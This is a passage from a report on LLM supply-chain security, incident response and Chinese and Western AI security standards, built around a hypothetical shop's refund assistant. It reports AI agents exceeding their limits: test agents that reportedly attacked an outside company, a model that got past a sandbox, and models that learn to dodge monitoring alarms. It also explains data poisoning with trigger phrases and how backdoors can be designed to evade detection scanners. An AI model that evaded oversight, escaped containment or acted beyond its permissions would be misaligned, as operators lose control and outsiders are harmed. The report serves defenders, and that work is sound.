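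| Outside services | The courier's tracking tool | Which suppliers receive customers' data? |
| Tests and limits | Results, dates, known weaknesses | Has anyone tested this version? |

Engineers responding to an incident search these records to decide which systems to update or switch off. The records might save days for a bank with 200 AI applications, but perhaps only an hour for a shop with one assistant. Google (2025) predicts that signed, machine-readable records could automate much of the response to a compromise, but it does not measure the saving.

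ShadowMQ also shows that these lists can miss copied code, because an AI-BOM normally names packages but not where each file inside them came from. When the vLLM flaw became public in May 2025, a company running SGLang could have searched its AI-BOM for vLLM and found nothing, even though its server contained the same faulty code. Finding such copies requires comparing source files.

Records of training data have larger gaps. Developers may treat their data sources as a trade secret, and a model trained on millions of web pages has too many sources for anyone to investigate each one. A hash can confirm that a dataset has not changed since publication, but the Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that it does not cover earlier changes. Gaps in the records also carry over to every model built from an earlier one. If the base model's developer disclosed nothing about its data, the shop can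 document its own fine-tuning perfectly and still not know all the data the finished model was trained on. OpenSSF is working with CoSAI to add information about training data to its signing format, but publishers will still have to supply it.

### The World Digital Technology Academy's standard

The Chinese companies Ant, Tencent and Baidu and the American companies Microsoft, Google and Meta agreed on a supply-chain standard for LLMs in September 2024 (Chen and Feng, 2024, *New AI supply chain standard brings together Ant, Tencent, Baidu*). The standard covers the whole life of a model and addresses risks such as data leaks, tampering and suppliers that break the rules. The World Digital Technology Academy (WDTA), a non-governmental organisation founded in Geneva in 2023 under a United Nations framework, published it.

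*Large Language Model Security Requirements for Supply Chain*, a summary by the vendor Precize, lists a bill of materials for machine learning, continuous monitoring and auditing, and "zero trust" among its key concepts. Under zero trust, a system checks every request, even one from inside the company's network. This would have made the ShadowMQ flaws much harder to exploit, because the affected servers accepted messages without authentication.

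These measures are much like those in CoSAI's and the Australian-led guidance, so a company that already follows either probably has little to add to its checks. The standard may be more useful to a company with both Chinese and American suppliers, which can ask all of them for the same records. It is unclear how much the American companies shaped the standard. Chen and Feng report that experts from both countries "drafted and reviewed" it, but don't say who did which, and the WDTA's earlier testing method had only Ant Group employees as lead authors.

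### Poisoned training data

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of every size tested, while 100 were not. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, adding documents that taught the models to produce gibberish whenever they read a certain trigger phrase. For the largest models, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

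Reading a sample of the data is unlikely to reveal so few poisoned documents. If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, a team that reads 100,000 at random has a 22% chance of coming across at least one.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach a model, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it survives the safety training that developers normally carry out afterwards. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a different planted behaviour. The gibberish result therefore does not show that someone could plant complex behaviour in a commercial assistant with 250 web pages.

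The results on fine-tuning are more relevant to the shop. When Souly and colleagues increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the same number of poisoned examples worked about as well. The shop therefore cannot count on honest emails to dilute a thief's invented complaints. It can limit how many emails from one account enter the training data and exclude emails from accounts that have never bought anything.

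### How well current checks detect planted behaviour

A model with planted behaviour can do well in ordinary tests because it behaves normally until the trigger appears. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents that sometimes made a hidden, harmful tool call, and standard benchmarks did not distinguish them from clean ones. A monitor that examined each tool call before it ran caught every harmful call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. But all the harmful calls were the same, so the monitor's detection rate for other attacks is unknown. The shop's assistant needs only a few tools, so a simpler defence is to have ordinary code refuse any call that is not on a short list.

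Other methods look for planted behaviour before anyone uses the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that gets a model to reproduce text it memorised in training, then searches that text for likely triggers. The scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% at the 95% confidence level.

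The scanner needs the model's files, so the shop could not use it on a rented model. Microsoft also reports that it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. Memorised text may reveal little if the trigger is a subject or writing style instead of a set phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner, though not Microsoft's complete method, by planting a trigger of this kind in a model. Only one of 512 samples of the model's output was related to the trigger.

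Attackers can also adapt to a published check. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method for checking a model's parameters without running the model. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases, but in none of the 16 cases where the attacker had designed the poisoning to evade it. The ordinary tests used two models, both small.

A clean scan is therefore weak evidence about a model from an unknown publisher. The shop would do better to choose a publisher with a reputation to lose, verify the signature and rerun its own tests on every new version. If planted behaviour still gets through, the refund caps limit the loss.

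## Monitoring and responding to incidents

A refund cap limits what the shop can lose, but it doesn't alert anyone to a problem. Suppose a customer asks whether her kettle has a filter. The assistant answers and also refunds her $45, although she never complained. The payment code allows the refund because it is below the $50 cap. To find out why this happened, an employee needs a record of what the model received and did, which the shop must have started keeping before anyone suspected a fault.

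### What the log has to contain

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) lists the information that investigators need. The table adapts it to the refund.

| Record | What the shop saves | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Request number | One number attached to every step, with times | Which email, search and payment belong together |
| Identity and permissions | The verified customer, the assistant's identity and the rights it had | Whether the payment code should have accepted the request |
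| Versions | The model version, system prompt and settings | Whether the refund followed a change |
| Input | The email and the text of each retrieved document | Whether any text called for a refund |
| Filter decisions | Each filter's score, threshold and action | Whether a filter missed or flagged that text |
| Output | The model's raw reply | What the model wrote before any filter changed it |
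| Tool calls | Every request, including refused ones, and its result | Whether the model or the payment code made the error |

The shop should save the text of retrieved documents, or fixed copies it can find later. If the log contains only "review 8812" and the reviewer has since edited or deleted that review, nobody can check what text the model received. Permissions also change, so the shop needs to record those that applied at the time.

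An investigator should not rely on the model's own explanation of the refund, because a model can produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its action. The payment system's log is better evidence, provided the assistant cannot alter it.

### How long to keep customers' emails

More complete logs hold more private data. CoSAI recommends privacy controls on logged prompts and advises companies to decide during system design what to retain.

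Deleting the log quickly protects customers, but companies sometimes learn of an incident months later. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, gives examples from AI developers' tests. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. If logs were kept for a typical 90 days, the first victim would have had six days left to save them, and the three companies' logs could already have expired.

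The shop could keep the text of refund conversations for a year and of other conversations for 90 days. If 2,000 of its 10,000 monthly emails lead to refunds, it would hold about 48,000 emails at any time, compared with 120,000 if it kept everything for a year. But a data leak is likely to happen in a conversation without a refund, so the shop should also keep a brief record of every request for a year, showing which customer wrote and which orders the search returned. This record is still personal data, but a thief would learn much less from it than from the emails.

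Few employees should have access to the full text, and the log should record each time one of them opens it. The shop also needs a way to suspend automatic deletion as soon as it suspects an incident. The National Law Review advises companies to reconcile evidence rules with their privacy duties before an incident.

### Detecting and containing the wrong refunds

The customer might report the mistaken refund herself, but people seldom do. The shop could also watch for unusual numbers of refunds. It pays about 66 a day, so 15 extra would raise the total to 81. If refunds arrive independently, the total reaches 81 by chance on about one ordinary day in 25, so an alarm at that level would go off falsely about 15 times a year. Counting refunds by product works better, because 16 refunds in a day would stand out clearly if this kettle normally has one.

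An employee then has to stop the refunds without destroying evidence. CoSAI advises making copies before containment, but the shop can turn off the refund tool immediately because this deletes nothing. It should copy the search index before removing any document, and the assistant's saved notes before clearing them. An organisation that rents its model cannot follow CoSAI's advice to copy the model's parameters, so it has to ask the developer to keep that version of the model.

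The assistant can keep answering questions while employees handle refunds. At two minutes each, 66 refunds take a little over two hours a day. If the shop shut down the whole assistant, employees would answer about 333 emails a day, which would take nearly 17 hours at three minutes each. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that failing to grasp the scope of an AI incident could lead to excessive shutdowns. Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises companies to work out before an incident what they can isolate and what harm doing nothing could cause.

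### Finding a cause that may not recur

The fault could be in ordinary code, but it could also be in a document or in the model's behaviour.

| Possible cause | Pattern in the log | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A product review contains a hidden instruction | The same review appears in the affected requests | Remove it and close the route it used |
| An employee changed the system prompt | Refunds begin with the new version | Restore the old prompt |
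| The developer changed the model | Refunds begin with the new model, across many products | Return to the old model, or keep the tool off |
| The payment code has a bug | The model requested something else, or nothing | Correct the code |
| The model makes an occasional mistake | No shared document or recent change | Measure the rate and tighten the tool's limits |

Investigators should not assume there was an attacker. Brennen (2026) reports that 95% of 169 AI incidents covered in the media between 1988 and 2021 were unintentional. Those incidents predate most LLM products, and attackers have had more reason to target AI systems since then, but accidents still happen.

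Suppose a recent review was in the logged input for every wrong refund. An engineer can test whether the review caused the refunds by replaying the customer's question on a copy of the assistant with a test payment system. Repeating the same steps in conventional software often reproduces a fault on the first try, but the assistant may need many replays. If the review causes a refund in 10% of runs, there is a 35% chance that ten replays will produce no refund. The engineer needs 29 replays for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

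The engineer should also replay the request without the review. If six of 50 runs with the review produce refunds and none of 50 runs without it do, the review is very probably the cause. If the review made no difference, the chance of all six refunds falling in the runs that included it would be only about 1.3%. The comparison is valid only if both sets of runs use the same model version, prompt and other documents as the original request. If the developer has withdrawn that version, the saved output may be the only evidence of how it behaved, and a replay without refunds on the new version does not show that the old one was unaffected by the review.

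### Repairing the assistant and keeping the test

Deleting the review stops this attack, but another reviewer could repeat it. CoSAI advises organisations to fix the underlying weakness and then try to reproduce the attack. For the shop, that means keeping reviews out of the input whenever the assistant can issue refunds. It should also check whether any affected conversations entered its training data. The shop can then turn the refund tool back on, starting with a few customers and having employees check each refund.

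The shop adds the case to its small attack suite by planting the original review in a test index and asking about the filter. A single run would usually miss a fault that occurs 10% of the time, so the shop runs the test 29 times, for about 17 cents. It also includes reworded versions of the review.

CoSAI recommends reviewing each incident within one to two weeks of resolving it and giving every improvement an owner and a deadline. It also suggests quarterly practice exercises. A small shop could start with one exercise in which an employee has to find and turn off the refund tool without help from the engineer who built it.

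The framework is a useful checklist, but it offers little evidence from real LLM incidents. Four of its five case studies concern attacks that researchers developed, and the fifth, a data breach at Capital One, did not involve an LLM.

### Ten practices for training and evaluation

The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) reports that in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents in a test coordinated a large attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and was not part of the test. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents. The case showed that a failure in a test environment can harm outsiders before anyone releases a product.

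On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for such incidents. The title uses "super intelligence" (SI), which is now US agencies' official term for AI. ExecutiveGov traces the work to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and a NIST workshop in May 2026, so it was not only a response to the summer's incidents.

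The table condenses accounts by the National Law Review and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

| Stage | Practice | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls | Give agents little access, route network traffic through a monitored gateway, and be able to stop them quickly |
| Prepare | 2. Prepare people | Hold drills, use outside auditors, and start only when senior leaders accept the risk |
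| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected activity | Define each agent's permitted actions and monitor the model, its software, the computer and the network |
| Detect | 4. Test and protect the monitors | Try to defeat them, and keep agents from interfering with them |
| Respond | 5. Preserve and analyse evidence | Save models, environments, logs and rejected tool calls; have people verify key facts |
| Respond | 6. Stop the activity | Shut down affected agents, pause similar ones and cancel exposed credentials |
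| Recover | 7. Verify containment before restarting | Rebuild from trusted copies and check that the new controls would have caught the incident |
| Report | 8. Work with affected parties | Notify them and share timelines and records |
| Report | 9. Notify the government | Make required reports, then share details of incidents and near-misses voluntarily |
| Report | 10. Inform the public | Share information where appropriate, as early as feasible |

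The agencies recommend "canaries", which are decoys that trigger an alarm when an agent reaches something outside its limits. The shop could do this by adding an invented customer's order to its database. No genuine request should retrieve that order, so any search that returns it is a sign that the access check has failed.

Incidents during training are more difficult to recover from, because a model trained to avoid whatever triggered an alarm may learn to avoid the alarm while continuing the harmful behaviour. The agencies therefore advise developers to choose repairs that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

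### When the AI system is the source

The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which the AI system is the source, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a system or its information. In a control incident, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards for limiting the task or ensuring human oversight. A near-miss stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Harm need not involve hacking, and the National Law Review gives unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders as examples.

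An agent's action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The agencies therefore exclude actions caused by prompt injection, because an attacker supplied the instruction, and behaviour that someone deliberately planted in a model. The definition is meant to cover cases in which the agent itself departed from its task. The distinction is sensible because blocking attackers would not fix an agent that exceeds its limits on its own.

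The refund caused by the planted review is therefore not a control incident. If the assistant found a way around the payment limits without such an instruction, that could be a control incident. An ordinary mistake within the limits probably would not qualify, because the action has to be significant and compromise the operator's controls.

The payment log may look the same in all three cases. Investigators can distinguish them only after examining the model's input, so the shop has to contain the incident before it knows which definition applies.

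TechRadar's contributor objects that the exclusion leaves a gap for companies that use agents or are attacked by them. The exclusion is less serious than he suggests, because existing cybersecurity guidance still covers prompt injection. His stronger point is that the recommended monitoring layers omit identity records, such as the credentials an agent uses on another company's system. A victim cannot inspect the agent's computer, but it can check which credentials the agent used and cancel them. Mitiga has a commercial interest in companies worrying about such incidents, although checking credentials doesn't require its products.

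The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. A shop has little use for the advice on preserving model checkpoints, but it can still follow the advice on shutdowns, protected logs and checks before restarting.

### What NIST plans to revise

NIST's main guide to incident response is SP 800-61. Its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), covers cybersecurity incidents. According to the Technology Policy Institute (2026), Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that its definition of an incident does not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. The agent may have used valid credentials and permitted tools, so there may be no intrusion to report.

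More than 400 people joined NIST's workshop on these problems on 14 May 2026. NIST summarised their findings in Internal Report 8621. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes four main gaps:

- **Monitoring:** Conventional tools watch networks, computers and accounts, and can miss prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour.
- **Containment:** Isolating one computer may not stop an agent that has access to several other services. Responders also need to cancel its permissions.
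- **Investigation:** The same conditions may not reproduce the same output.
- **Suppliers:** Model developers and cloud hosts may control the records and the means of repair.

Participants recommended recording more of a model's reasoning. This could help investigators, but written reasoning can be as misleading as a model's later explanation, and a developer may not share it with deployers.

MeriTalk reports that participants also worried about agents failing faster than people can react. An employee who reads an alarm after ten minutes is too late to stop 500 automated payments, so the shop's daily cap has to apply automatically.

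NIST plans to update SP 800-61. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. Part B would be most relevant to cases such as the invented returns policy. NIST may also revise SP 800-92, its guide to managing logs, and SP 800-150, its guide to sharing threat information. It also plans to set up a community of specialists to exchange lessons and a task group on monitoring and containing agents.

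The plan has no deadlines. The last two revisions of SP 800-61 came 13 years apart, in 2012 and 2025 (Nelson, 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*), so the shop should not wait for the next one. Workshop participants recommended contract terms on evidence, audits and incident notices. The shop can ask for these when it next renews its agreement with the model's developer, including terms that set how long the developer keeps its logs and how soon it will report a fault.

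## Chinese industry guidance and state standards

Companies usually have to satisfy a government regulator before launching a public chatbot in China. Chinese guidance is therefore more closely tied to the state than OWASP's or CoSAI's, although large technology companies help write it.

### The organisations involved

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online services. National Technical Committee 260 (TC260) writes China's cybersecurity standards but does not enforce them. According to Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy, regulators such as the CAC refer to TC260's specifications when they enforce AI rules.

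The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research institute under the industry ministry. It publishes reports and runs tests, partly through the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), a group of companies and institutes led by CAICT. The alliance published voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. By January 2026, 22 companies had signed them, according to CAICT's report on AI security governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026).

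Companies also draft state standards. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the organisations that drafted China's main standard for generative AI services, including Ant Group, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, universities and a police research institute. Two of China's largest banks helped to write TC260's draft guide to securing AI applications, *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026). Deployers therefore have a more direct role in these standards than in CoSAI's shared responsibility framework.

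### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". The drafters of the generative AI standard used "security" in its English title, but CSET mostly translates the word as "safety" because the standard deals more with accidents and unforeseen problems than with sabotage.

Because the word is so broad, one document can cover hacking, wrong answers and forbidden speech. The standard lists 31 risks in training data and generated content:

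- Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or harming the national image, but also promoting terrorism or pornography.
- Nine are kinds of discrimination.
- Five are commercial violations, such as revealing trade secrets.
- Seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy.
- Two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

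CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* likewise notes that a draft standard for training data includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule under safety and security.

The 31 risks concern what a text contains, not how an attacker gets into a system, so they do not include prompt injection. Under a separate clause, providers are to monitor inputs for injection attacks, but the clause sets no numerical limit.

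### The 2024 white paper

Ant Group, Tsinghua University, Zhongguancun Laboratory and others took a similarly broad view in *Large Model Security Practice (2024)*, released at a conference in Shanghai in July 2024. AntTech's *2024 Large Model Security Practice Whitepaper Unveiled at the World AI Conference* (2024) summarises the paper's three aims as security, reliability and controllability. Security covers data, models, systems, content and ethics. Reliability means consistent and accurate answers, and controllability means that people can understand the system and intervene.

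The white paper's main example is Ant Tianjian, an Ant product that combines an evaluation platform, which tests a model for weaknesses, with a defence platform, which protects the model in use. The pairing is sensible because engineers can turn each failure in testing into a new rule for the defence platform's filter. But if both platforms use the same list of attacks, the filter can score well and still miss attacks that are not on it.

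Ant reported that more than 20 outside institutions used the product. It also claimed that the defences around a government assistant could handle 500,000 attacks at once, which measures capacity rather than how many attacks they stop. The white paper acknowledged that evaluations at the time concentrated on content, and it left complex agents as a future challenge. Ant, Tsinghua, China Telecom, Huawei and others published a white paper on agents in September 2025, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *First White Paper on AI Agent Security Governance* (2025).

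### CAICT's framework for industry

CAICT argues that companies can no longer secure AI by patching one problem at a time. Its framework combines management and technical work at three stages. The table gives examples of each.

| Stage | Management | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Decide which risks are acceptable; assess effects on people and society when a project begins | Screen training data; train the model to refuse harmful requests; carry out red teaming |
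| Deployment | Test settings, outside data and guardrails before launch | Scan software for flaws; restrict network access; filter inputs |
| Application | Build risk checks into daily work; complete the required registration | Limit access; verify identities; monitor for incidents |

Western guidance calls much of the early work shift-left. CAICT advises companies to set security requirements during planning and to test candidate models in the setting where they will be used. The shop could test three models by sending each the same 300 hostile emails before choosing one. The choice is especially important for deployers because, as CAICT points out, a company that builds on another organisation's model can only add filters or outside documents afterwards, and these do not remove flaws in the model itself.

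CAICT also reports that companies running DeepSeek's model on their own computers often used Ollama, a program that by default opened a network port without requiring a password. Attackers could use that port to steal data or stop the service. A scan before launch would find the open port in minutes.

The report contains many examples but little evidence of their effects. For instance, Postal Savings Bank of China combined a keyword filter with a small fine-tuned model during development. CAICT reports that this greatly reduced improper output, but gives no figures.

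A slide version of the report cites OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications, according to *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* in ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeff Ding. The longer prose version does not mention OWASP, and its framework follows project stages instead of OWASP's ranking. OWASP therefore probably influenced only the description of threats.

Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a legal commentary on China's agent policy of May 2026, draws more on OWASP's list for agents. In one example, almost the same as the shop's, a customer-service agent that should only look up orders issues refunds because its permissions are too broad. The commentary adds that the company could be liable for failing to set reasonable limits.

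### Data checks and pass marks

The main standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is more specific than most of the guidance from OWASP or the CSA because it sets minimum sample sizes and pass marks. The refusal thresholds in the last two rows come from Tech Jack Solutions, and the other figures come from CSET's translation.

| What the provider checks | Minimum test | Requirement |
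|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | A random sample | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Filtered training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | A bank of 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | At least 90% free of those risks |
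| Questions the model should refuse | A bank of 500, with 300 sampled | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | A bank of 500, with 300 sampled | At most 5% refused |

Providers also need a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which they update weekly. They update the question banks monthly, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the exact test.

A 90% pass mark allows up to 100 of 1,000 answers to contain forbidden or harmful content. The questions deliberately cover risky subjects, though, and the standard applies the limit to the model's raw output. Filters can remove some of the failures before users see them.

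A more serious weakness is that the pass mark applies to all the answers together. The bank needs only 20 questions on privacy. If a provider uses all 2,000 questions and the model reveals private information in all 20 of those answers, its score falls by just one percentage point. A hard gate for serious failures, such as the one IMDA recommends, would prevent this.

The test for unnecessary refusals is better than WDTA's method because it fails a model that refuses everything. The sample is also large enough to be useful, since a model that wrongly refuses 8% of acceptable questions has only about a 3% chance of passing. Some of the questions the model has to answer concern China's political system and history, so a provider cannot meet the content rules by blocking all political subjects.

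The data checks are poorly suited to detecting deliberate poisoning. A large source containing the 250 or so poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used would easily pass a 5% limit. A separate clause of the standard tells providers to inspect models for backdoors (planted behaviour) and suggests ways to remove them, but not how to find them.

### From a recommended standard to registration

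The catalogue entry *Cybersecurity technology* (2025) lists the standard as recommended, which is what the "T" in GB/T means. Its practical force comes from the 2023 Interim Measures, which regulate generative AI services directly. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes an earlier draft of the requirements as a supporting document that makes the Measures more specific.

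The standard is mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports their registration with the authorities. For a public chatbot, the process works roughly like this:

1. The provider builds the keyword list and question banks.
2. It tests its training data, the model's answers and the model's refusals.
3. It completes a security assessment and files the service with the regulator before launch.
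4. It repeats its own assessment after important updates to the model.

Regulators and outside testers can also use the standard as a reference. A provider that ignored the pass marks would probably have to convince them some other way that its service was acceptable.

Registration can affect when products reach the market. In 2023, companies delayed chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules, then released several major products after the rules took effect in August, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Standard.

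The standard defines a service as providing content to the public, so an assistant that only a company's employees can use does not count as one. The shop's assistant does write to the public, but its answers about kettles are unlikely to shape public opinion, so the shop would need to ask the regulator or a lawyer whether it has to register.

Registering a service does not control copies of the model behind it. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) acknowledges that users may remove the safety mechanisms from an open model, and that developers cannot update every copy. This is a large gap because many leading Chinese models are open-weight.

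### Three versions of TC260's framework

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework covers more than the standard but has less legal force. TC260 has published a new version every September since 2024.

| Version | Main risks | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Flaws in AI systems and harm from their use | Advice for different kinds of organisation; a scenario in which AI escapes human control |
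| 2.0 (2025) | The same, plus "derivative" risks to society and the environment | Five risk levels; advice for each stage of a system's life |
| 3.0 (2026) | The same three categories, with separate entries for agents and for robots and other physical AI | An appendix on managing agents; more detail on testing new products under supervision |

Accounts differ on which version of the framework introduced the derivative risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* and China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) say version 2.0 added them, whereas Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* places them in version 1.0. The accounts probably classify the risks differently, since SESEC notes that version 1.0 already covered some ethical problems.

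Version 2.0 sets risk levels, from low to extremely serious, based on where a company uses the system, how capable it is and how many people it affects. An assistant that can issue refunds should therefore have stricter controls than one that only tracks parcels.

The agent risks in version 3.0 fall into four groups: identity and permissions, planning, tools, and memory. They overlap heavily with OWASP's list for agents. The new appendix calls for giving each agent a unique identity and only the permissions it needs, and for human approval of high-risk actions, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026), a Korean commentary. When a company retires an agent, it should cancel the agent's credentials and stop any remaining processes. A company that has followed CoSAI's advice on agent identity would already have done much of this.

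Other parts have no counterpart in OWASP's lists. TC260 treats foreign export controls as a supply-chain risk, because they can cut off chips and software. It also discusses models that resist shutdown, deceive testers or break out of a test environment. Chinese models may also break out of test environments. The Standard says researchers reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past a sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute.

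TC260 drafted version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's guidance, according to the state news agency's announcement, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (新华网, 2026). The framework is still not mandatory. Wen Yuheng, a law professor, told China Central Television that regulators may nevertheless use it as a benchmark, according to China Daily.

The rules for agents may soon become stricter. The Standard reports that the May 2026 document requires developers to get better at blocking improper agent behaviour and recovering from it, although Mondaq classes it as policy. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Until it is final, companies can use the appendix to version 3.0 as a reasonable guess at what regulators will want.

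### CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark

CAICT created its AI Safety Benchmark with more than 30 organisations through the alliance. The benchmark uses over 20 attack methods, including prompt injection, and more than a million pieces of test data covering legal and political limits, data security and social ethics. The second version of its framework, from 2025, covers content, protection, applications, particular settings and advanced risks. A separate set of more than 15,000 tests covers models that write code.

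The published results are much narrower, as CAICT's January 2026 report gives scores only for hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported output. Language models hallucinated in more than 10% of tests, and models that also handle images or other media did so in more than 30%. The language results covered 15 models, which varied widely, according to ChinAI. Such scores could help the shop avoid a model that invents returns policies, but they do not measure how often a hostile email leads to a refund.

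Ding also observes that the benchmark's updates have become narrower. The first round, in April 2024, included tests of whether models sought power or were hostile to humanity, while the May 2025 update reported only on hallucinations. CAICT may be rotating subjects rather than dropping the other tests, but outsiders cannot track progress on results it doesn't report. However, CAICT's benchmark was the only one of the three Chinese safety benchmarks Ding checked that had regular updates.

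CAICT acknowledges that the industry has not agreed on test methods, data or measures, which makes results from different institutions hard to compare. Its benchmark would be more useful to deployers if CAICT published attack success rates for each model, with the number of attempts and a sample of the prompts.

### Reasons for the approach and doubts about it

Chinese institutions present security as a condition for using AI widely. CAICT argues that unresolved risks prevent industries from benefiting from the technology. Wen wants protection to match the risks that emerge as a technology develops. TC260 proposes supervised trials that allow companies some mistakes. This reasoning supports early checks on high-risk products without imposing the same burden on every chatbot.

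Officials also want several parties to check each system. Li Yangchun, of a research institute that helped draft version 3.0, describes a combination of self-assessment, outside verification and spot checks by regulators in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, says in the same report that China still lacks regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails.

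CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) raises the more basic concern that the standards mainly serve to suppress content the Communist Party dislikes. The test requirements partly support this. GB/T 45654 requires at least 50 questions on each risk in its "socialist core values" and discrimination categories, but only 20 on each of the others, including privacy. CSET also recognises that some of the risks, such as bias and leaks of personal data, are common international concerns. A foreign company could reuse the standard's sampling methods and refusal tests but write its own questions.

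CSET also doubts that Chinese developers will follow the stricter rules while racing to release new models. This suspicion is reasonable, but CSET gives no compliance figures to support it. The registration process gives providers of public chatbots a strong reason to pass the tests, but less reason to continue weekly keyword updates after launch.

CSET's complaint about late publication is easier to verify. The authorities issued GB/T 45654 in April 2025 but did not post the text until 30 June, four months before it took effect. They finalised two related standards that April, on training data and data labelling, and by December CSET had found no public copy of either. Small developers had to work from old drafts, while companies on the drafting committees could prepare early.

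## National policy in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Singapore

The United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore mostly publish voluntary guidance on AI security, so a company that launches a chatbot there does not usually have to register it or meet a pass mark, as a provider in China might. The European Union has binding duties, but they apply mainly to high-risk uses and the most powerful models, and the shop's chatbot falls into neither category. Voluntary guidance can still affect the shop, because lawmakers, business partners and insurers can require the shop to follow it.

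### How voluntary guidance gains force

| Route | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Citation in law | A law names a framework and rewards or requires its use | Ohio's data protection law |
| Presumption of compliance | Regulators assume that a company following an approved standard obeys the law, unless evidence shows otherwise | Harmonised standards under the EU AI Act |
| Government purchasing | Agencies buy only from suppliers that meet the guidance | Cloud services for US agencies |
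| Audits | An assessor checks a supplier, and buyers ask for the report | ISO/IEC 42001 certificates |
| Contracts | One company makes another promise to follow the guidance | Security rules for card payments |
| Insurance | An insurer asks about security before it sells a policy | Questions about how employees log in |

A 2018 Ohio law gives a company sued over a data breach a defence if its security programme reasonably conforms to a framework on the law's list, which includes the CIS Controls and NIST's control catalogue, SP 800-53. The law does not require companies to adopt a framework.

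The shop's contract with its bank already requires it to follow the security rules for anyone who accepts cards, which are written by a council that the card companies set up. Banks could one day use their contracts to require security rules for assistants that issue refunds.

An insurer can also enforce a promise about security. In 2022, Travelers sued to cancel a policy, claiming that its client had overstated its use of two-step logins, and the client agreed to the cancellation. If the shop tells an insurer that its payment code enforces a refund cap, it should first check that the code does so.

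Courts and regulators may use guidance to judge whether a company took reasonable care, even when no law or contract names it. National Law Review's *Technological Shifts Compel New Executive Orders for AI and Quantum Computing* argues that recent federal actions are changing the meaning of "reasonable security". It says companies that use AI need a register of AI risks and an incident response plan. After a leak, a customer's lawyer could ask why the shop's search ignored the customer's identity when free guidance recommended checking it.

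### Executive Order 14409

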